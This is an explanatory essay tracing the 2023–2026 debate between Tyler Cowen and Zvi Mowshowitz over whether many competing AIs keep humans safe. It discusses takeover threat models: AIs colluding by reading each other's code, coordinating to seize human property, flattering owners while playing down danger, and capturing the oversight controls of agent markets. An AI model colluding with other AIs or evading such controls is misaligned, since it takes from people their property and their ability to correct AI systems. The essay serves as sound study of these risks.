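# Tyler Cowen and Zvi Mowshowitz on whether many competing AIs keep humans safe

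## What is in dispute, and the first exchanges of 2023 and 2024

Tyler Cowen and Zvi Mowshowitz are American writers who have argued since 2023 over whether people would be safe in a world with many powerful AI systems. Cowen is an economist at George Mason University and a co-founder of the blog Marginal Revolution. In a magazine interview quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world". Mowshowitz writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, which includes a long weekly roundup of AI news. He thinks that if companies build AI much smarter than people, people will by default lose control of the future.

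Cowen and Mowshowitz both write about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, and alignment, which means making an AI pursue what its developer or user intends. An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein distinguish a future shaped by one superintelligence from a future shaped by several. More broadly, a multipolar world is one in which many AIs, companies or states hold power and none dominates. The alternative is a hegemon, a single state, company or AI strong enough to set the rules for all the others.

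The hope that many AIs will keep people safe can mean two things. One is a claim about agents, that if one AI tries to defraud people or seize power, other AIs will notice and refuse to help, raise the alarm or fight back. The other is a claim about companies, that no AI developer can abuse its position for long because customers, staff and investors can go to a rival. Either could be true without the other. A single company with no rivals could run a million agents, all copies of one model with the same faults. Or five companies may compete hard while the agents they have sold strike deals that none of the five would approve. The obvious way for the claim about agents to fail is collusion, in which AIs act together against people's interests. The claim about companies is weak in a different way, because competition that hurts careless companies may also hurt a company that is slow because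 it is careful.

### The exchange of March 2023

The argument began with Cowen (2023), *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on 27 March, which makes neither claim. Cowen started from the observation that most living Americans have known a world in which America dominated much of the globe and technology did not change radically. American dominance was now under strain, he wrote, and AI was about to bring radical change. He argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw the effects of fire or fossil fuels, and nobody at the start of printing had any real idea that it would bring the scientific revolution and the wars of religion. He concluded that the right response to a forecast of doom is "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He added that destruction is much easier to describe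 than a complicated, coherent world, so people who keep reasoning about the future from a blank slate will talk themselves into pessimism.

Cowen himself raised the objection that no one would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground is not an option, because the old stability will end with or without AI. He therefore preferred to go ahead and gain cheaper intelligence, help against other existential risks, and a somewhat longer period of American dominance. He saw no prospect of an international agreement and no case for waiting while China caught up.

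This argument does not depend on there being many AIs. The word "decentralized" occurs once, in the closing lines, where Cowen writes that "we designed/tolerated our decentralized society so we could take the plunge". He is referring to human society and its openness to invention. The post's only comment on the balance of power favours a hegemon, the United States. Cowen's preference for a close race between AI companies dates from 2026.

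Mowshowitz replied the same month, almost line by line. He answered the charge of false precision with an argument that needs no detailed forecast. If people build something smarter and faster than themselves that can also copy itself, he argued, somebody will give it a goal. Control over resources and events helps to reach any goal, so the system will take control if it can. He thought agnosticism made the outlook worse, because very few of the possible minds, or possible arrangements of matter, would preserve anything people care about. Someone with truly no idea of what is coming should therefore expect to lose what they care about. He also thought a decent forecast of fire's effects had been possible, namely that humans would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value.

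The step from agnosticism to pessimism is weaker than the rest of the argument. Assuming a random draw from all possible minds is no more neutral than treating every future as equally distant, as Cowen does. Companies train AI on human writing and sell it to human customers, so the draw is far from random, though the exact degree is unknown.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected more briefly in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He pointed out that having no idea how something will go is no reason to think it will go well, and put his own estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 percent. This is a good answer to Cowen's talk of distant possibilities, but it does not address his other premise, that standing still is impossible. Mowshowitz said more about that premise. He granted that nobody was going to stop GPT-5, but wrote that if everyone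 must board some plane eventually, the sensible thing is to work on airplane safety first. He added that if racing China really is the lesser evil, people should say what risk they are accepting, whether 5 percent or 50, and not treat an undefined risk as if it were close to zero.

*Wizards and prophets of AI*, an outside account of the wider debate, places the deepest disagreement here, in how much anyone can know or predict about AI. Neither man changed his position much that year. Russ Roberts interviewed both on his economics podcast, EconTalk. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023), Cowen said in May that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain. Mowshowitz appeared in June (Roberts 2023).

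### When every AI does as it is told

So far the argument could have been about a single AI. Mowshowitz discussed a world with many in a weekly roundup in September 2023, while answering another of Cowen's posts. He was optimistic about lost jobs, fake videos and similar disruption, but pessimistic about alignment. He then supposed that researchers had solved alignment, so that every AI obeyed its owner, and asked how competition would shape a world with many superintelligences.

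A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions will be slower and make worse decisions than a competitor that lets a superintelligence decide. It loses business, so it either does the same or shrinks. Governments face the same pressure, and so do the owners of AIs when they choose how much freedom to allow, because an AI with fewer scruples and more freedom to acquire resources and copy itself will beat a tightly restricted one. Some people will also release AIs from human control for ideological reasons.

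No AI in this scenario disobeys anyone, and the differences need not be large. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and the one run by AI grows 10 percent a year while the one run by people grows 5 percent. After fifty years the first is about ten times as big as the second, though no one has decided that people should stop running firms. The argument about gradual disempowerment, which the two men took up in 2025, starts from the same worry. Holding back is even harder with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Mowshowitz expected someone to remove any such model's safeguards within two days of its release.

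A reader objected that a properly aligned superintelligence would negotiate with the others, get humanity a generous share of the universe and keep people safe while they decided how to use it. That might work, but it assumes AIs that have humanity's lasting interests as their own goal, which is much more than following an owner's orders.

Cowen and others say that governments cannot agree to slow AI down. Mowshowitz also argued that anyone who believes this has little reason to expect the owners of many superintelligences to reach an agreement, since that would be far harder than an agreement among a few laboratories or two governments now. He was less fair to earlier work when he said that almost nobody had seriously tried to model a world with many superintelligences. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, names two people who had thought about it: Robin Hanson, whose *The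 Age of Em* imagines an economy of emulated human minds, and Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection would favour AI systems.

### Cowen's economy of AI agents

Cowen gave his fullest account in these years of a world with many AIs in a January 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Cowen (2024), in *My new podcast with Dwarkesh Patel*, described the interview as covering, among other topics, what Hayek, Keynes, Smith and other economists can tell us about AI. Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and that market prices let them coordinate without one. Cowen told Patel that AI agents will "replicate markets on their own". He predicted that they will develop their own currencies, perhaps starting with Bitcoin, and a system of property rights that starts from something like NFTs (digital certificates of ownership). He expected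 their share of the economy to be small at first and then grow.

Patel suggested that AIs would find it faster and cheaper to deal only with one another. Cowen saw no reason for two separate economies. He said that if he wanted a proofreader, he would tell his AI assistant to hire one and pay it in whatever currency it takes. Because other people would have assistants too, he expected the cost of doing business with humans to fall, and the gains to go to those who are good at judging what to delegate.

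Mowshowitz published long notes on the interview. He accepted much of this as a baseline, provided that people get past some other dangers first, but complained that Cowen stopped there. Cowen often tells his readers to "solve for the equilibrium", meaning work out where a process settles once everyone has adjusted to it. Mowshowitz applied this to self-interested AIs, which would compete with one another and to persuade people to give them money and authority. The AIs best at gaining resources would end up with most of them. He asked how people would survive in that economy, and admitted that he could not see how to model the question without assuming the answer.

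Someone defending Cowen could reply that people would live as owners. If they hold the land, the shares and the AIs, and the law protects their title, they can have an income even when nobody wants their labour. The law article *AI Rights for Human Safety* offers a reason why AIs might accept such an arrangement. In its game-theoretic models, people and AIs have conflicting goals. By default, each side does best by permanently disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict does both great harm. The right legal rights for AIs could change those incentives and make peace the better choice. This supports an economy that people and AIs share, but it helps less with the case Mowshowitz described in September 2023, in which the AIs are obedient and the owners themselves keep handing over control.

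### How far AI can exceed human ability

Most of this depends on how capable AI can become. Cowen spoke when GPT-4 was the usual point of comparison, and he doubted that anyone could keep turning up "the dial on smarts" beyond something like a GPT-5.5. He told Patel that some problems may have no answer, and that perhaps the universe is not legible enough for any mind to unite general relativity with quantum mechanics. He expected networks of AIs to be highly productive but constrained by human habits, law and regulation. Beyond some point, he thought, having billions of copies would matter less than the quality of the best model and how well people had fitted it into their other systems. He expected a return to the pace of change of the early twentieth century, and found growth of 10 percent a year for decades implausible.

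Mowshowitz thought physics was the wrong test, because an AI that never unifies the two theories could still outdo people in practical fields, which determine who holds power. He thought Cowen's predictions were mostly excellent if AI stalls near human level, but that Cowen was assuming this without saying so.

A reader of the notes gave a better argument for a limit than Cowen had. The reader argued that copying an ability is much easier than discovering one, which is why twelve-year-olds can learn calculus, and that AI learns mostly by copying what people have written. To go further, it must gather evidence from the world, which is slow. Another reader replied by citing Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had told Patel in an earlier interview that a network that predicts people well enough has learned what produces their behaviour and can extrapolate to a person wiser than any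 who has lived. The first reader still expected AI to overtake people eventually, but more slowly.

Near human level, AI agents are something like a very large new workforce. People keep the tasks at which they are relatively good, they can usually tell when an agent has cheated them, and a firm loses little by keeping human managers. Far above human level, a firm that keeps human managers falls further behind every year, and its owners cannot judge the advice they follow. AIs may still check one another, but people could no longer tell whether the checks were working or repair them if they failed. So Cowen can be right about markets among agents of roughly human ability while Mowshowitz is right about what happens when agents far exceed it.

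### The hegemon in Cowen's argument

Cowen's greatest long-run fear in the interview is cheap energy rather than AI itself. He worries that energy will become so cheap that a nuclear weapon costs $50,000, and that society will fall back into something like the medieval Balkans with far fewer people. He told Patel that the strategy that has "worked best so far" is for relatively benevolent nations to become hegemons, so he wants the United States, Britain and perhaps some others to dominate AI. Near the end he repeated that relative safety has historically come from hegemons, and said one hopes that one's own "stays good enough". He called this "a deeply fraught proposition". He said the American government has a long history of killing and enslaving people, and that leading in AI could make it worse.

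Mowshowitz put this more strongly than Cowen had. In Mowshowitz's notes, Cowen holds that the only safety available comes from a hegemon that stays good. In the transcript, Cowen makes a claim about the historical record and admits that the strategy "may not work forever". The hegemons he refers to are all nations, not AIs.

With that correction, Cowen's position looks fairly coherent. One country, or a few allies, would dominate, and many AIs would trade under their laws much as firms do now. But Mowshowitz still has a point, because a country can dominate AI only if somebody in it decides who may use the strongest models. The country would have to stop releasing them as open-weight models, since that gives them to every rival, and Mowshowitz thought the government would also need to monitor large concentrations of computing power. It is hard to see how AIs with their own money and their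 own property system fit under that much control, and Cowen did not explain it. Mowshowitz also complained that Cowen's AI is strong enough to decide which country dominates yet too weak to produce 10 percent growth, but that complaint seems mistaken to me.

 The United States became a hegemon without decades of growth at that rate, because all it needed was an edge over its rivals.

Cowen told Patel that he might think very differently if international cooperation were very possible, or if no other country could make progress on AI. When he spoke of a decentralized world in 2024, he mostly meant that no authority can stop everybody, and that none ever could. This is a limit on policy, and he did not offer it as a source of safety. He said it might make him more pessimistic than the people he was criticising. He also complained that some very smart people had taken China's 2023 draft rules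 on AI as a sign that China would not compete. Mowshowitz, who took the remark to be about him, replied that he had meant only that China was restricting its own developers, so the United States could adopt some rules without losing the race.

### Whether many agents would stay separate

Cowen told Patel that he would worry greatly about one mind that could control everything, because something might corrupt it. That is a reason to want many minds, as long as they remain independent. In his notes, Mowshowitz credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent theorist of AI risk, and others with an argument that they might not. The argument is that very capable agents that can model each other closely, or read each other's code, could cooperate so easily that a world that began with many of them would end up behaving as if it had one.

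The prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, shows how this could work. Two agents each choose to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both cheat they get 1 each. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Agents that choose once, without seeing each other's programs, will both cheat, since cheating scores more whether the other cooperates (5 against 3) or cheats (1 against 0). But if each can read the other's program first, one of them can follow the rule "cooperate with any program identical to mine, and cheat all others". The other agent then gets 3 if it adopts the same program and at most 1 if it runs anything else. It does best by adopting the program, so the two cooperate without a court or a history of trust.

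Agents that could make such deals about anything could also agree on how to divide what people now own. Having thousands of parties to the deal would not help the people left out of it. Mowshowitz gave this possibility substantial weight but did not call it certain. There are practical obstacles to such deals. Present AI systems are networks of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code, and an agent would have to be sure that the program it saw was the one actually running. But people and nations make and keep agreements without reading source code, and AIs might do so by similar means.

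Cowen has his own reasons to take the idea seriously, because he had argued in earlier work that under anarchy, where private agencies sell protection and there is no state, the agencies would come to act together. Anarchies "have a fair degree of collusion if they survive", he told Patel, and by collusion he meant rivals acting together for good or ill. He thought it was most likely in a payments network, whose members can expel anyone who won't cooperate. AI agents with their own currencies would also need some way to settle payments. When Patel asked whether the argument applied to cryptocurrency, Cowen doubted it, because people can create new currencies more or less at will. He expected "waves of centralization, decentralization, and natural checks", and called this his intuition. Although that remark was about crypto, it is the closest he came in the interview to saying that AI agents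 would check one another.

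## The February 2025 exchange over gradual loss of human control

In February 2025 Cowen said outright that a world with many AIs would keep itself in balance, which he had only hinted at in the 2024 interview. Readers had asked him to comment on a new paper by six researchers, and Mowshowitz answered his comments almost sentence by sentence. The exchange is their most direct clash, although Mowshowitz thought Cowen was replying to an argument the paper did not make.

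### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. They think this is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because none of these institutions can run without people. Firms need workers, whose wages make them customers. When the paper came out, labour's share of American GDP had stayed near 60 percent for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate, and even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal. Harmful ideologies are limited too, because a movement that ruins its followers tends to die out with them.

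If AI does all this work, economies and states will need people less. No modern economy or state has ever run without human labour, so nobody knows how much of their good behaviour depends on it. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded by oil or similar income and can therefore care less about its citizens' consent. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by taxes on AI profits. The comparison is suggestive but loose. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, though it still needs Norwegians to work.

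Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small, voluntary transfers of work and decisions to AI. Each transfer makes sense to whoever makes it. An AI works without rest, and a firm can copy it for the price of the computing power and pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. Firms also stop training people for jobs they expect to automate, which makes the next transfer easier.

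Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection that the economy, the state and culture would correct one another. They answered that each can just as easily make the others worse, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both law and public opinion. Fixing a problem in one can also move it to another. If a government supports people who have lost their wages, those people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The proposed remedies include taxes on AI income, rules that keep people in important decisions, and AI delegates to represent people's interests. But Kulveit and colleagues wrote that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the gradual loss of human control, and that making each AI follow its designer's intentions would not be enough.

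### Cowen's case for "checks and balances forever"

In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a short post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was "very far from convinced". He asked when humans were ever in control. If they never were, they cannot lose control to AI. He also mentioned Robin Hanson's worry that no reliable competitive process keeps culture from drifting in bad directions.

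He then noted that the paper predicts humans in general will lose power, not that a few rich people will own all the AI. Yet people were already cloning the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for "ridiculously small sums of money". He asked why the future would not be fairly decentralized, with lots of checks and balances and plenty of human ownership.

The DeepSeek example supports only part of this. A cheap copy gives someone an AI model, but not the chips, power stations and land needed to run it on a large scale. If everybody has the same model, nobody can charge much for it, and the income goes to whoever owns what is still scarce.

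Cowen's most original argument compares people living among AIs to an individual living in society. With or without AI, one person has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against him, and never will. Yet this rarely happens to anyone except extreme criminals, because the other members of society do not collude enough to exploit him. In the same way, people might live safely among AIs that could crush them by acting together, as long as the AIs don't do so. Cowen thought AIs in China were unlikely to collude much with AIs in America, and pointed out that "the evil rich people" do not collude much either, especially across borders. He suspected that any serious attempt to model worldwide AI collusion would produce results that counted against the paper, and concluded that "checks and balances forever" was by far the more likely outcome.

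The argument has some force, because it describes a way people can be safe without having any power. But Cowen leaves out other things that protect a lone individual. The laws that protect him also protect everybody else, and employers, political parties and armies need people like him. Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. People can also ruin someone without ganging up on him. When richer people move into a town and rents double, a pensioner may have to leave, even though the newcomers have never met one another.

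### Mowshowitz's answer

Mowshowitz replied in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thought Cowen could not set aside two ideas: that people will own and therefore control every AI, and that any threat must come from AIs coordinating. He was delighted with the paper and thought it made the case better than his own attempts, including one from September 2023.

Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they have to keep control of the future even though AI is better than they are at essentially everything. His reply to Cowen is about Phase 2, so he assumes, as he did in his 2023 argument, that every AI obeys its owner.

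Mowshowitz had already described this competitive pressure, in which people, companies and states all gain by letting AI decide and those who refuse lose ground. He now stressed that an owner gets the most from an AI by giving it a goal and leaving it alone, so many AIs end up acting with no owner directing them. He proposed this last step as an assumption that the paper does not state. None of this requires an AI to be misaligned, disobey an instruction, revolt or collude with another. One of his readers had noticed that the paper never uses the word "collusion".

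Mowshowitz agreed that no single body was ever in control, but said that people have been the most powerful decision-makers on the planet and that their preferences, very unequally weighted, have mostly shaped what happened. When an institution failed them badly enough, they could stop working or rebel, and it had to change. He then used Cowen's own point to argue that if nobody was in charge and people did well only because the incentives happened to favour them, they will do well only as long as those incentives last, and AI changes the incentives. This is a good reply because it relies only on what Cowen had already granted.

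Mowshowitz also compared the future position of people among AIs to that of monkeys among people. Monkeys survive because many humans want them to. Checks and balances between humans do not keep monkeys alive or get them what they want, so a balance of power among the strong may do nothing for the weak. This is the gap in Cowen's argument about the lone individual. But the comparison fails in one respect, because people build the AIs and start out owning everything the AIs use, while monkeys did not build humans and never owned what humans use.

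He thinks competition among AIs makes the outlook worse. If AIs compete as hard as he expects, no AI will be in charge either, and none will be able to stop the competition from using up what people need to live. People could keep their influence in the long run only if they managed to "effectively collude against AIs", which he thinks would be very hard. If Cowen is right that large groups seldom collude successfully, that is bad news for people too, since they would have to collude on a larger scale than ever before.

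Mowshowitz said he knew of no good solution and that all the known options seemed horrible. He went through the paper's proposals and favoured trying a tax on AI income, but asked how anyone would tell it apart from human income once most people work under an AI's direction. He argued that if the law required human approval for important decisions, people would approve things they did not understand, and AIs would find humans willing to act as fronts for them. His most hopeful plan was to solve alignment first and then ask the aligned superintelligence how to solve the rest, provided that nobody had taken an irreversible step by then. He said it was not impossible that someone already had, and that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model had left humanity with no way out that it would be willing to take, but he gave little support for this. Cowen had cited DeepSeek as a reason for optimism.

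### A shrinking share of a growing economy

A calculation that neither man gives helps to show where they disagree. Suppose two groups of firms start with equal wealth. People make the decisions in the first group, which grows at 5 percent a year, and AI makes them in the second, which grows at 20 percent. After 20 years the first group is 2.65 times as rich as it was and the second about 38 times, so the first group's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 percent to about 6 percent.

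Whether its owners are worse off depends on what they want to buy. They can afford at least 2.65 times as much clothing or medicine, and more if AI has made these things cheaper. But nobody can make much more land. Total wealth has grown about 20-fold, and if land prices have risen as much, their money buys only about an eighth as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their say over where the economy goes, from absolute disempowerment, in which AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become hard to afford.

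The main question is whether people's safety depends on how much they have in absolute terms or relative to everyone else. Cowen's view is strongest if the absolute amount matters. Switzerland produces less than 1 percent of the world's output, yet its people are rich and safe. But they also have an army, and neighbours who gain from trading with them.

In *Dos Capital*, written around the turn of 2026, Mowshowitz conceded that he would be delighted to have a thousand times his present wealth and never age, even if other people owned galaxies, so long as the political order was stable. But he worried that "sufficient wealth soon becomes power". Both men could therefore accept the 6 percent as an income, but they disagree about whether whoever controls the other 94 percent would take it.

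The result also depends heavily on the growth rates. If keeping people in charge lowered growth by only one point, from 20 percent to 19, the first group would still have about 46 percent of the total after 20 years. Mowshowitz's argument holds only if human decisions are a large and lasting handicap. That is plausible if AI is far more capable than people, but nobody has measured the size of the handicap.

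### Who would own the firms that AI runs

The calculation doesn't specify who owns the faster firms. If people own both groups, human wealth has grown about 20 times, and people's only loss is that they no longer make the business decisions. This is the best reply to Mowshowitz, and Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, worked it out in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson disputed the inference that AIs acting without human direction would keep the proceeds. He argued that an owner can still compete by letting the AIs make as much money as possible without oversight and then collecting it. Savers already do something like this when they hand their money to a fund manager.

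Davidson added that if AIs earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, they are so easy to copy that competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, which leaves them nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax it.

This is also why Mowshowitz was a little unfair to Cowen. He was right that collusion has nothing to do with the paper's argument. But Cowen's question about ownership was reasonable, and the paper contains little about how AIs would come to own capital, beyond the remark that some "may even effectively own themselves".

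Davidson's defence does not lead to the wide ownership that Cowen expected, because Davidson thought a small fraction of people would hold most of the capital. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, also expect inequality to grow without strong redistribution. They argue that production currently needs both labour and capital, so extra hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them. Once robots can do that work, this limit disappears and the capital owners' share of income can rise towards 100 percent.

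Mowshowitz agreed that this follows if humans go on owning the capital and the law protects their claims forever, but he doubted both conditions. He argued that if AIs are allowed to own property, the ones told to maximize their returns will end up with nearly all of it. He also argued that if AIs aren't allowed to own property, they will find it very difficult to do business. The second claim is weak, since trustees and company treasurers routinely handle other people's money without owning it.

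Kulveit replied to Davidson in the comments on the post. He pointed out that property rights hold only while a state enforces them, so a world where people live on capital or benefits depends more on the state. Another commenter, writing on Kulveit's behalf, explained that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, but a pensioner who loses their pension might. Kulveit also argued that a title can outlast any real control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it.

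Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he tried to defy Parliament. If AIs took power like that, it would be an ordinary violent takeover, not a gradual one. The paper has a better precedent, credited to Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many of those families stayed comfortable for generations, so this is evidence for relative disempowerment, not absolute disempowerment.

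In an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi grants that AIs will own capital but denies that people would lose theirs. He assumes that AIs may have no use for human labour and that people live entirely on the returns from what they own. He argues that AIs with their own property would still respect human property, because seizing it might upset capital markets in general. He therefore disputes the premise that a small share of the wealth cannot be safe.

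Mowshowitz, who knew of Assadi's proposal when he wrote *Dos Capital*, expected AIs to coordinate at some point to take human property while respecting one another's, as has often happened to groups that were wealthy but otherwise powerless. This reply makes his argument depend on AIs acting together. Competition alone can explain why the human share shrinks, and it may also price people out of land and energy. But to seize what people still own, rather than just outbid them, many AIs would have to agree on whose property to take. Cowen's doubts about collusion are therefore relevant after all, though at a later stage than the one the paper describes.

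### Whether people in power would give it up

Davidson also disputed the premise that competition leaves nobody able to stop. He argued that the few dozen people who lead the American and Chinese governments and the main AI companies have strong selfish reasons not to lose control. If alignment works, each can have a truthful AI adviser that warns them of coming dangers. Because these leaders are few and deal with one another repeatedly, anyone who breaks an agreement can expect retaliation. Davidson guessed that everybody losing power even though alignment is solved was ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also thought that a gradual process would leave time to respond.

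Although the loss of control is called "gradual," Mowshowitz found it plausible that the point of no return could come within one to five years, long before people began to die.

One of Kulveit's co-authors did not think self-interest would save the leaders either. A leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting his AI take over afterward. If some leaders accept, the rest have to match them or fall behind. Kulveit doubted that a few dozen people control states and large companies, since the person at the top often serves the institution more than he controls it. He asked whom a government's AI would obey. If it obeys the president personally, the republic turns into a dictatorship, which citizens and officials would resist. If it obeys the institution, there may be no human left with real power over it.

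Davidson then made a more concrete case for the other side than the paper's. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. In his scenario, people who gain from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it, and they prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger. Companies stop selling truthful AIs because those make them look bad. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AIs that keep more than 99 percent of what they produce for their own purposes. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but mainly for AIs that are somewhat misaligned.

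That qualification counts against Mowshowitz's boldest claim, that people as a whole lose control even if every AI does as it is told. He explains why owners would stop making decisions, but not why all of them would lose their income or the power to give their AIs different goals. His argument is much stronger for the majority who own little capital and hold no office. Davidson agrees that states will have less reason to serve these people once their work has no value, and neither he nor Cowen explains what would make up for that.

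## AI agents in large groups, December 2025 to autumn 2026

Cowen and Mowshowitz argued about collusion in February 2025 without any large group of AI agents to look at. Eighteen months later they had two examples, a social network for bots and an OpenAI test that went badly wrong. Before either of these, Cowen had found a line of research he admired on groups of agents.

### Krier's notes and patchwork AGI

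In December 2025 Cowen reposted, without comment, notes by Séb Krier, who works at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier* (2025). Krier thinks most innovations come from cooperation within organisations and competition in markets, so people overrate individual intelligence. He doubts that one model will do everything, since running it costs money and it can take in only so much text at once. He wrote that when many agents deal with one another, institutions start to matter: what the rules reward and punish, what agents may say to each other, and how they settle conflicts.

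Cowen then linked to a paper by Krier and four DeepMind colleagues. In the Marginal Revolution post *Séb Krier, continued* (2025), he called it "some of the most important work of our time".

Most AI safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will arrive as a single system that its developer can test before release. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that it may instead arrive as patchwork AGI, in which general intelligence comes from many limited agents working together. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and asks a second to find company filings and news. A third extracts the figures, a fourth analyses the trends, and the first writes up the result. None of them could have produced the report alone. With enough specialists, and standard ways for agents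 to find and hire each other, the network might come to do anything a person can, although nobody designed it to.

The economic case for this is that most tasks don't need the best model, so businesses buy cheaper ones. The danger is that nobody may notice when the network as a whole becomes very capable, because it has no release date and a better program for assigning tasks could suddenly raise its abilities.

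### A market with walls

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and law. Agents would trade in a market separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, either completely or except for a few connections that people control. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking a risky job, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently. A tamper-proof ledger would record its actions, and a reputation system would shut out agents that broke trust. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or halt trading when activity rose too fast. Insurers, auditors and regulators would monitor the market from outside.

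Tomašev and colleagues support Cowen in one important respect. They suggest that many agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate transactions between agents more easily than they can read the thoughts of one mind. This is a more specific reason to prefer many AIs than Cowen had given.

But in this design the rules keep people safe, and having many agents is not enough. Tomašev and colleagues list collusion among the dangers, and note that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating, just by observing the market. They also expect safety checks to make agents slower and more expensive, so agents that use them may lose business to agents that don't. Mowshowitz had made the same argument about firms that keep people in charge. Tomašev and colleagues propose a safety certificate that lets an agent charge more, which only works if customers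 will pay more for certified agents.

The plan also fits badly with Cowen's 2024 picture of agents trading freely in their own currencies, because a person would have to approve payments that reach the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues admit that every restriction makes the market less valuable, since its value comes only from its ability to affect that world. They also admit that a capable system might overwhelm the human approvers with requests. Somebody also has to run the registry and the emergency stop, which makes them a small hegemon within the market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture those controls.

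Many of these safeguards do not exist yet. Cowen's praise was a single sentence, and he did not say whether he agreed that the safeguards were needed or mainly liked the picture of many agents in a market.

### Whether AIs would need to trade

*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, a reply to Krier's notes, calls Cowen a typical example of an economist who applies familiar tools where they don't fit. It argues that people trade because they cannot share their minds. A lawyer who wants to know medicine has to study for years or pay a doctor, but an AI could copy the relevant part of another AI's network like a file. The post adds that specialised models seldom last, because the next general model absorbs what they do well. It concludes that an advanced AI would not need prices, contracts or property, just as the two halves of a brain don't.

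Readers objected that two copies of a model working for different companies will know different secrets and serve different clients, so they become specialists anyway. They also noted that copies that keep learning at work may drift too far apart to share what they have learned. Another reader asked how AIs would come to trust each other, since a dishonest AI can gain by cheating other AIs as well as people.

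The post is persuasive about copies that belong to one owner, but much less so about AIs with different owners. An American company and a Chinese one keep their best models apart because they are rivals, and easier copying does not change that. The problem for Cowen's argument is that one owner's million agents may amount to a single party. The older theory that very capable agents could end up acting as one assumes they can make reliable deals, but copies of the same model with the same goal may hardly need a deal.

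Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue for teams of agents that think differently, because such teams search more widely and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. For example, most researchers blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid for decades, and an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. Singer and Garzino Demo add that a model criticising its own work is not an independent check, because it still has the gaps in knowledge that caused the mistake. Giving a model different instructions helps somewhat, but they expect errors to differ most between models with different training data or designs.

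Their subject is discovery, not safety. The point about self-criticism applies to both, since an AI that monitors copies of itself will tend to miss the same problems they do. The general argument for diversity applies less well to safety. A laboratory benefits if one agent in a hundred has a brilliant idea, but having a hundred different agents also makes it more likely that at least one of them is dangerous.

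### Moltbook

The first large public group of agents appeared on 28 January 2026, when the developer Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a site modelled on the discussion forum Reddit. AI agents write the posts and people can read them. According to an opinion piece from the Boston radio station WBUR (2026), Moltbook had over 37,000 AI users in its first few days and 1.5 million within a week.

Cowen wrote a column about Moltbook for The Free Press, an online magazine, and posted an excerpt on Marginal Revolution as *My Free Press column on Moltbook* (2026). He thought the bots' conversation was more mundane than the famous examples suggested. Rohit Krishnan, an AI expert, had measured it and found that the bots kept returning to a few favourite themes, repeating themselves and each other with small variations. A fairly small share of the bots did much of the talking. "Made in our own image,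 indeed," Cowen wrote. He expected bots eventually to say almost everything, including conspiracy talk and very unpleasant politics, and he predicted more AI-run networks during 2026, some of them created by bots. None of this seemed to alarm him, and he said he was delighted to hear from a bot that had written to him looking for work.

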